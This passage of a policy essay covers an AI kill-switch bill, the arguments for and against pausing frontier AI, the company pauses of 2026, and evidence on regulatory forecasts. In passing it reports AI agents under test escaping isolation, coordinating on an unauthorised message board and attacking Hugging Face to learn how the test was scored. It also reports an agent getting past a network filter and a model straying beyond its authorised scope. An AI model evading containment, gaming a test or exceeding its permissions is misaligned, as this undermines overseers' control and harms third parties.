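Reason also cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", abandoned partly because it would have concentrated control over the internet in the government's hands and threatened speech. Lieu's bill is much narrower, since each order would apply to one company's system, but the order would take effect before any court reviewed it. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's order first, though getting one could cause delays in an emergency.

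In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

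Anthropic could thus already switch off its models without a new law, but it had no way to cut off only the users the order covered. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and kinds of use. It would also require the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version. These provisions could make future shutdowns less disruptive, although companies would still have to collect more information about users to separate them by nationality.

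The bill also requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the general rules. An emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but this requirement does not mention the people who depend on the system. If a hospital used the model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could hurt patients. Congress could require the department to weigh such harm before each order, unless the delay would endanger lives.

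Broadband Breakfast points to the opposite problem, a gap in the bill's coverage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. Lieu could close the gap by covering unreleased models and any test in which a system escapes its controlled environment.

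## Pausing frontier AI development: would it backfire?

Governments could go beyond requiring an off switch for each AI model and stop companies from training stronger ones. Opponents of safety measures usually argue for delay, but with a pause, the supporters do. Opponents of a pause predict that it would make AI more dangerous, or that people would die of diseases AI could have cured in time.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

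In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his own AI company that July.

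The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that governments rarely pause new technologies, so advocates of an AI pause bore the burden of proof. She predicted that safety research would stall, that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and that work would move underground or to countries with weaker rules. She opposed even a pause that every country joined, because enforcing it would require a world authority that might become a permanent tyranny. One reader answered that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks the risk from AI is significant has already met the burden of proof. But even if the risk is significant, it doesn't follow that a pause would reduce it, which is what Belrose disputed.

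In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue during a pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

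A month later, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

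In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because of the attack at Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up AI development. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If the chance of a $300 billion attack in the coming year is 1 percent, a safeguard that would prevent it is worth $3 billion a year, and each month of delay costs $250 million. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to put that chance at zero, but one attack is not enough to tell whether it is 1 percent or 10. Better isolation might also have prevented the incident at far lower cost than a pause in training, so the incident is stronger evidence for requiring secure tests than for stopping development.

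### Who wants to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that he wanted companies to take longer over each advance but not to stop training. He hoped this would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

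Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier". According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Bloomberg had reported the day before Amodei's essay appeared that Altman told employees he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face can begin before any release.

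ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

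Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more than a slowdown. Their bill would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Chips would continue to get cheaper during a pause on training larger models. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, making it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could train far stronger models in a single step. Belrose feared such a jump because researchers find and correct faults by working with each new system, and a jump would skip the systems in between. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps.

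On her assumption, computing power per dollar would have risen 15 percent during the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, hardly enough for a dangerous leap. That figure understates the effect, because companies would also have bought more chips and found more efficient ways to train models. If these changes together had quadrupled effective computing power each year, it would have doubled in six months and grown 16-fold in two years.

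A jump of this kind can at most return AI to about where it would have been without the pause. It makes people less safe only if the lost chance to learn from the intermediate systems outweighs the time gained for research. Belrose also argued that AI progresses gradually by default because returns to extra computing power diminish sharply. If she is right, 16 times the computing power should produce much less than a 16-fold advance.

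Governments could also lift a pause in stages. If they phased out a ten-year pause over five years, the computing power per dollar that companies could legally use for training would double every 10 months instead of the usual 30. Belrose warned of this faster growth, but it would be much less abrupt than an overnight change. If they phased out a six-month pause over one year, this figure would rise by 52 percent in that year instead of 32.

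Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out, but Amodei's proposed law would not need one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an agency would block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match, rather than stopping all training until a set date. Companies could then resume one model at a time. But Amodei's essay proposes no values for the thresholds, and if the agency set them badly, many models could still become legal at once.

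### Rivals who catch up

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explained in its summary of the 2023 debate that if the United States paused and China did not, the United States would end up with the same models and a smaller lead. This race argument is weak against a state disclosure law, which takes little of a developer's time, but a one-year pause could shorten the lead by a year.

Losing a lead makes the world more dangerous only if the developer who catches up is less careful. Suppose the risk depends on who first reaches some dangerous level of capability. A careful company has a 70 percent chance of being first, and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. A careless rival has the other 30 percent chance of being first, and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, so the total risk is 8 percent.

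Suppose a pause lets the careful company cut its risk to 3 percent. The total risk falls to about 7 percent if the rival's chance of being first rises only to 35 percent, but climbs to about 10 percent if that chance rises to 60 percent. The pause backfires once the rival's chance exceeds 42 percent.

How much ground the rival gains depends partly on how much it can copy from the leader. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, so a leader that stops releasing models gives its followers less to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants chip restrictions and measures against unauthorised distillation and model theft, to keep China from overtaking during a slowdown.

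A leader's speed can also make its rivals move faster. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is inducing others to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, a leader that slowed down might slow its rivals too, and would then lose less of its lead than the length of the pause suggests.

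The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical longer-term danger in which the United States shuts down its AI laboratories after a frightening film. Some researchers emigrate, and within one to four years other countries that care less about safety have brought AI back to its pre-ban level. The essay offers this as an illustration rather than a prediction. It identifies a real weakness of a national ban but provides no evidence of how many researchers would leave.

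According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants an extra year or two, which is longer than either lead. An American company that stopped for that long while everyone else continued would probably fall behind, so his plan depends on getting others to slow down too.

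### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. It once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, even if no other developer paused. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

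The new condition is based on the argument about rivals. If leads are as short as Amodei says, Anthropic would not have to pause in most of the situations where the old pledge would have mattered. A company with no significant lead is also under the most pressure to release a model before its safeguards are ready.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to withdraw the pledge whether or not rivals would have overtaken it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that they would have. It is better evidence that a voluntary promise to pause may not survive competition. A promise to pause if named rivals did the same would answer the argument about rivals, provided outsiders could check whether they had all stopped.

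Anthropic continued to pause work after the policy change. Later in 2026 it delayed some of its own work without waiting for its competitors, though only for weeks at a time.

### When only careful developers comply

The most careful developers are the most likely to join a voluntary pause, leaving less careful ones to continue development. A law would reduce this problem but not remove it. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, that the least cautious researchers would take jobs in countries without a pause, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. The philosopher Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into military projects with less public oversight.

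Google's releases show that a call to slow down has little binding force. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Google had probably planned these releases long before. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but that support apparently did not require Google to hold anything back.

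Scientists have kept a voluntary pause before. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and most of the work resumed after a 1975 conference set safety guidelines. But the biologists were mainly academics, with much less money at stake than AI companies have.

Supporters of an AI slowdown rely more on verification. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. It would be much easier for inspectors to monitor the few companies that can afford the largest training runs than to monitor every laboratory.

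Amodei doesn't think voluntary cooperation is enough, because a single company that refused could endanger everyone. He wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that this makes the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. That is a reason to limit the agency's powers and let courts review its decisions. The danger also grows with the length of the pause, because as chips become cheaper and smaller, more people can train a powerful model and the authorities would have to monitor more of them.

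### Safety research on old models

Belrose expected a pause to bring a "winter" for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers would have had to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general systems to study and instead wrote theory and ran toy experiments, much of which she considers useless or misleading. The comparison is loose, because researchers in a 2023 pause could have studied GPT-4, a far more capable system than anything they had before 2020.

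Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He compares research on the risks of that year's models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He thinks researchers would have plenty to study even if no stronger model appeared for a year.

The Hugging Face attack supports one of Belrose's claims and counts against another. Researchers with only GPT-4 could hardly have discovered that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack nobody had asked for, so they needed newer models to find the problem. But Belrose also wrote that alignment research was doing well and that it was "hard to imagine" how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. Three years later, much more capable systems were still doing serious things their developers did not want.

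Companies can pause other work and continue safety research. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, but exempts safety work. If alignment and capabilities research are "almost inseparable", as Belrose claims, a company could exempt most improvements by describing them as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check how it applies the exemption.

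A badly written law could also waste researchers' time. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a manager tells a safety researcher to stop looking for dangerous abilities and instead fix the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because an outdated law requires it.

### Bostrom's calculation

A pause also postpones the good AI may do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

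Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI eventually prevented nearly all of those deaths, each six-week delay in its arrival would mean about 7 million more deaths. This figure is close to an upper limit, because AI may prevent far fewer deaths, and a six-week delay in training one model might not delay a cure by six weeks.

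Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400. Launching at once then increases average life expectancy if

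(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. To find out how long to wait, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. The calculation needs four quantities:

- A: the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
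- r: the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If it removes 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m: the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- n: the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The two effects balance after

t = (1/r) × ln[A × (m + r) / (m − n)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

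| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research makes little progress, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

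The choice of whose lives count has the largest effect on the result. Bostrom counts only people now alive, so he does not count the loss of future generations as part of the harm of extinction. Suppose instead that a planner wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. If the initial risk from AI is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 29 years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for a planner with this goal. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set that analysis aside to keep the text from growing longer.

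The huge gain in lifespan matters almost as much. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the same case would be about 11 years. The model also assumes that only the average lifespan counts. By that standard, killing 97 percent of people so that the rest live 1,400 years is slightly better than giving everyone 40 years. Bostrom's later models partly address this by valuing extra years less the longer a life already is. With them, the best wait is somewhat longer, but the overall pattern remains.

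Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also assumes that safety research will go fastest once the full system exists and researchers can test it. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. If so, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and wait months or a few years before releasing it widely. This pattern of progress is plausible, for the reason Belrose gave about weak models, but Bostrom has no data on the rates.

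In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist. That fits the paper's advice on development, but it also argues for a pause just before deployment. Bostrom writes that his models do not by themselves support any policy, but a commenter on the paper expected people to quote them in favour of acceleration.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and the benefits of advanced AI would never arrive. Legislators can reduce that danger by writing an end date into the law, though a fixed date might end the pause before developers have adequate safeguards.

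### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks | Safety and security after the Hugging Face attack |
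| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents that evaded controls |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better alignment and security |

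OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

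OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of the August pauses. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. It gave up more later that month when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

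Anthropic's November delay did not follow any incident, according to Amodei. Diario TI reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move over 100 more, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Nobody has published how serious those problems were or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay. The company also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

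Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise would be surprising if investors generally believed Anthropic had just given up its lead.

Häggström thought Anthropic had offered far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he criticized the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. He optimistically assumes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the waits add up to 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

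The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag about four months behind the frontier. OpenAI's two-week pause was about an eighth of that gap, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks while open developers continued at their usual speed, a four-month lead would have shrunk to about two and a half months. But Anthropic stopped much less than all progress, since a company can improve its existing models while it postpones pretraining the next one.

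These pauses were therefore too short and too limited to test most of the predicted side effects. On Belrose's assumption about chips, computing power per dollar grows by only 3 percent in six weeks, so the absence of a sudden jump afterwards would not be evidence against her prediction. A rival can't build a data centre or recruit a new research team in that time either. Because the companies chose to stop, the pauses also provide little evidence about how developers would evade a law. Nobody can observe what Google would have released if Anthropic had started pretraining in November.

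Longer pauses would also have different kinds of effects depending on who joined them. A long pause by one country would give rivals time to respond, and researchers and investors time to move. An international pause would remove much of the rivals' advantage if everyone complied, but it would create new dangers from secret projects and powerful inspectors. One company's six-week delay can't show which of these effects would be larger.

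Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027. If Anthropic did not start pretraining until March, the delay would match the lag that Epoch estimated. Researchers could then check whether open models had caught up with Anthropic's, and how far they trailed the models of companies that had not waited.

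## The record of such forecasts and the evidence offered for them

Few forecasts about AI rules have been properly tested, because legislators rewrote or postponed most of the measures. Readers can still judge a new forecast by the evidence its supporters offer and by how similar forecasts turned out.

### Citations in public comments

When a US federal agency considers a rule, it usually publishes a proposal or a request for information and lets anyone comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in such comments on AI. They selected 40 dockets (the files on particular proposals or requests) from ten agencies and obtained 13,698 comments. After they dropped comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without usable text, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the citations,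 and it found about four-fifths of the links and footnotes in comments they had labelled by hand.

Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length. The last column applies their ratios to a business comment of typical length, which cited about four.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 9.6 |
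| Civil society group | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes both technical reports and company blog posts.

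Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, while civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Citation counts can't support that conclusion, because the researchers did not record which policy a comment favoured or how it used its sources. A group that cites nine sources may be citing all of them for one side. The researchers also did not check whether any claim was true. A comment with no citations can still give the agency information unavailable elsewhere, such as which product a company would withdraw and what compliance would cost.

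Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. The industry's case may therefore be better documented than it appears from the companies' own comments.

The study does not separate predictions of side effects from other claims. A citation supports a prediction only if it would have been harder to find had the prediction been false. Almost anyone can find nine papers that favour their position, so the number of citations should hardly change the estimate of how likely a prediction is, whereas one good study of a similar rule might change it a lot. Still, Tran and colleagues fairly point out that thin documentation is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, since companies should meet the high standard of evidence they ask of legislators.

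Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), whom Tran and colleagues cite, compared the sources that supporters and opponents used in comments on US tobacco rules. Opponents relied more on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. The same comparison for AI rules would be more useful than a count by type of organisation.

### Testimony that AI is unstoppable

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses often presented the development of AI as unavoidable, which implies that rules meant to slow it would be futile. The evidence that they did so often is thin, partly because a single researcher classified the testimony. The paper also quotes only one industry witness making the claim outright, Nvidia's William Dally, in his remark about the genie and the bottle. It infers the same belief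 from the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Senators made the claim too. Cory Booker used the same image of the genie, and Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Dally at least gave a reason that others could check, which was that the algorithms are public and software can travel anywhere. No government can recall published software for that reason, but governments might still be able to slow the training of the next frontier model, which needs a large data centre.

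The paper also argues that it is contradictory to describe AI as inevitable and yet so fragile that regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if the speaker means that AI will be developed somewhere and that regulation affects where. But then the argument is about foreign rivals and needs evidence about them.

Claims can also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A legislator who counts lost benefits as a side effect of regulation has to distinguish such hopes from existing benefits.

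### Rules that produce evidence

Opponents of a safety measure often say that its supporters have not proved the danger. Lofgren, for example, wrote in a letter against SB 1047 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding such evidence can prevent people from ever getting it.

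Evidence is limited partly because companies hold much of it and gain little by publishing it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because the documents may be used in court. Past success is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch.

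Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Scientific ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps reduce that ignorance. Their list of 15 process measures includes registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

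SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model was a substantive rule, but the safety plans and audits it required were process rules, and a lack of evidence about catastrophes was a poor reason to reject those. Colorado postponed its impact assessments, which also delayed the evidence they would have produced.

Process rules can still be burdensome. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst a few companies would file unnecessary paperwork. But CEQA, the environmental law that OpenAI invoked against SB 53, is also largely a process rule, and it became a burden because projects must wait for approval and opponents can sue. A duty to report incidents creates neither problem, but a required audit could create both if legislators made a model's release depend on it.

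Casper and colleagues also consider the fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their answer applies to new legislation, but not to court rulings like those that extended CEQA.

### Tobacco, climate and saccharin

To show how familiar the demand for proof is, Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess which one concerns AI. In the first, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, Fred Singer calls the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third, which concerns AI, comes from Lofgren's letter.

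The passages do sound alike. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how industries used scientific doubt to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

But the three speakers had different evidence available to them. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. In 1990 the uncertainty was real, and the United Nations climate panel itself expected that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect would take a decade or more. Singer was wrong to treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait, because early action was easier to reverse than a changed climate. In 2024 nobody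 had observed mass casualties from an AI model, so Lofgren's premise was true, and the dispute is about what follows from it.

Sometimes the people who ask for more evidence are right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin because high doses caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban, ordered further study and required a warning label in the meantime. Researchers later found that the mechanism in rats does not apply to humans, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. Congress had postponed the substantive rule and adopted a process rule at once, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend.

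An industry is likely to ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so the request is almost no evidence of danger or safety. Its resemblance to tobacco companies' rhetoric doesn't show that AI companies are wrong. The tobacco companies' own research discredited them because it contradicted their public statements. The equivalent for AI would be internal test results that contradict what a developer tells legislators. Rules on disclosure and whistleblowing would help reveal such results.

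### What Bommasani and colleagues want

Casper and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. The paper argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Its four milestones included a taxonomy of risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them.

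They also objected that five of the authors had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. Fei-Fei Li, for example, had co-founded the company World Labs. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but still did not name them. Readers have reason to give the authors' judgment less weight, but they still have to assess the argument on its merits.

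The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article applied its high standard only to policies that are hard to undo, and it also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no specific role. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani and 19 co-authors published in *Science*, says more about how to obtain evidence. They wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it, and they supported making companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

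Scientists can produce and summarise evidence, but the AI field has no body that establishes what experts agree on. Bommasani's *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, take on this task and learn from the UN climate panel. This would help legislators who hear a different expert from each side, although a consensus process could itself become a reason to delay safety measures.

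Both groups therefore support process rules that produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule needs when the possible harm is irreversible.

### Predicted and actual costs

Numerical forecasts are the easiest to check. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted costs of 28 regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules, with later estimates of their actual costs. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

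Predictions of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were more balanced for the environmental and workplace rules, where they were too low about as often as too high. They were consistently too high for rules that gave companies a financial incentive, partly because companies found cheaper, unforeseen methods. Much of the error in total cost came from overestimating the number of units, because some companies did not comply or there was less pollution to remove than the government had assumed. A rule that cost less than expected may therefore also have achieved less. In support of this, a 2005 US Office of Management and Budget review of 47 rules found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more.

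These comparisons mostly test the government's own forecasts of compliance costs. They provide little evidence about how accurate opponents' forecasts were, and none about side effects such as companies withdrawing products. The researchers could also only use rules that had already been studied, which may not be typical. The results are a mild reason to expect a cost estimate to be too high, but for a figure like the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act, the errors in the calculation are a much stronger reason.

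### Apps after Europe's data-protection law

A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, comes closer to measuring a side effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

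Most apps attract few users, but developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed, so when they launch half as many, consumers lose some that would have been popular. Using an economic model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run the law reduced the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

Critics of technology regulation can reasonably cite this result, but it has weaknesses. The law applied to nearly every app with European users, which leaves no good comparison group. Google also removes apps that break its own rules, so the law may not explain every exit. The estimated loss does not include the value of better privacy. Some apps may also have closed because they depended on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop, and those exits would have been an intended effect.

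In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. This comparison may overstate Europe's loss, because an investor who moves a million euros from Europe to the United States widens the gap by two million.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

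Italy provided a test of such forecasts about restricting AI. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Developers complained about losing a tool they used every day, and an Italian programming site warned that the block severely threatened the competitiveness of the country's developers and businesses. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, economists could use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries.

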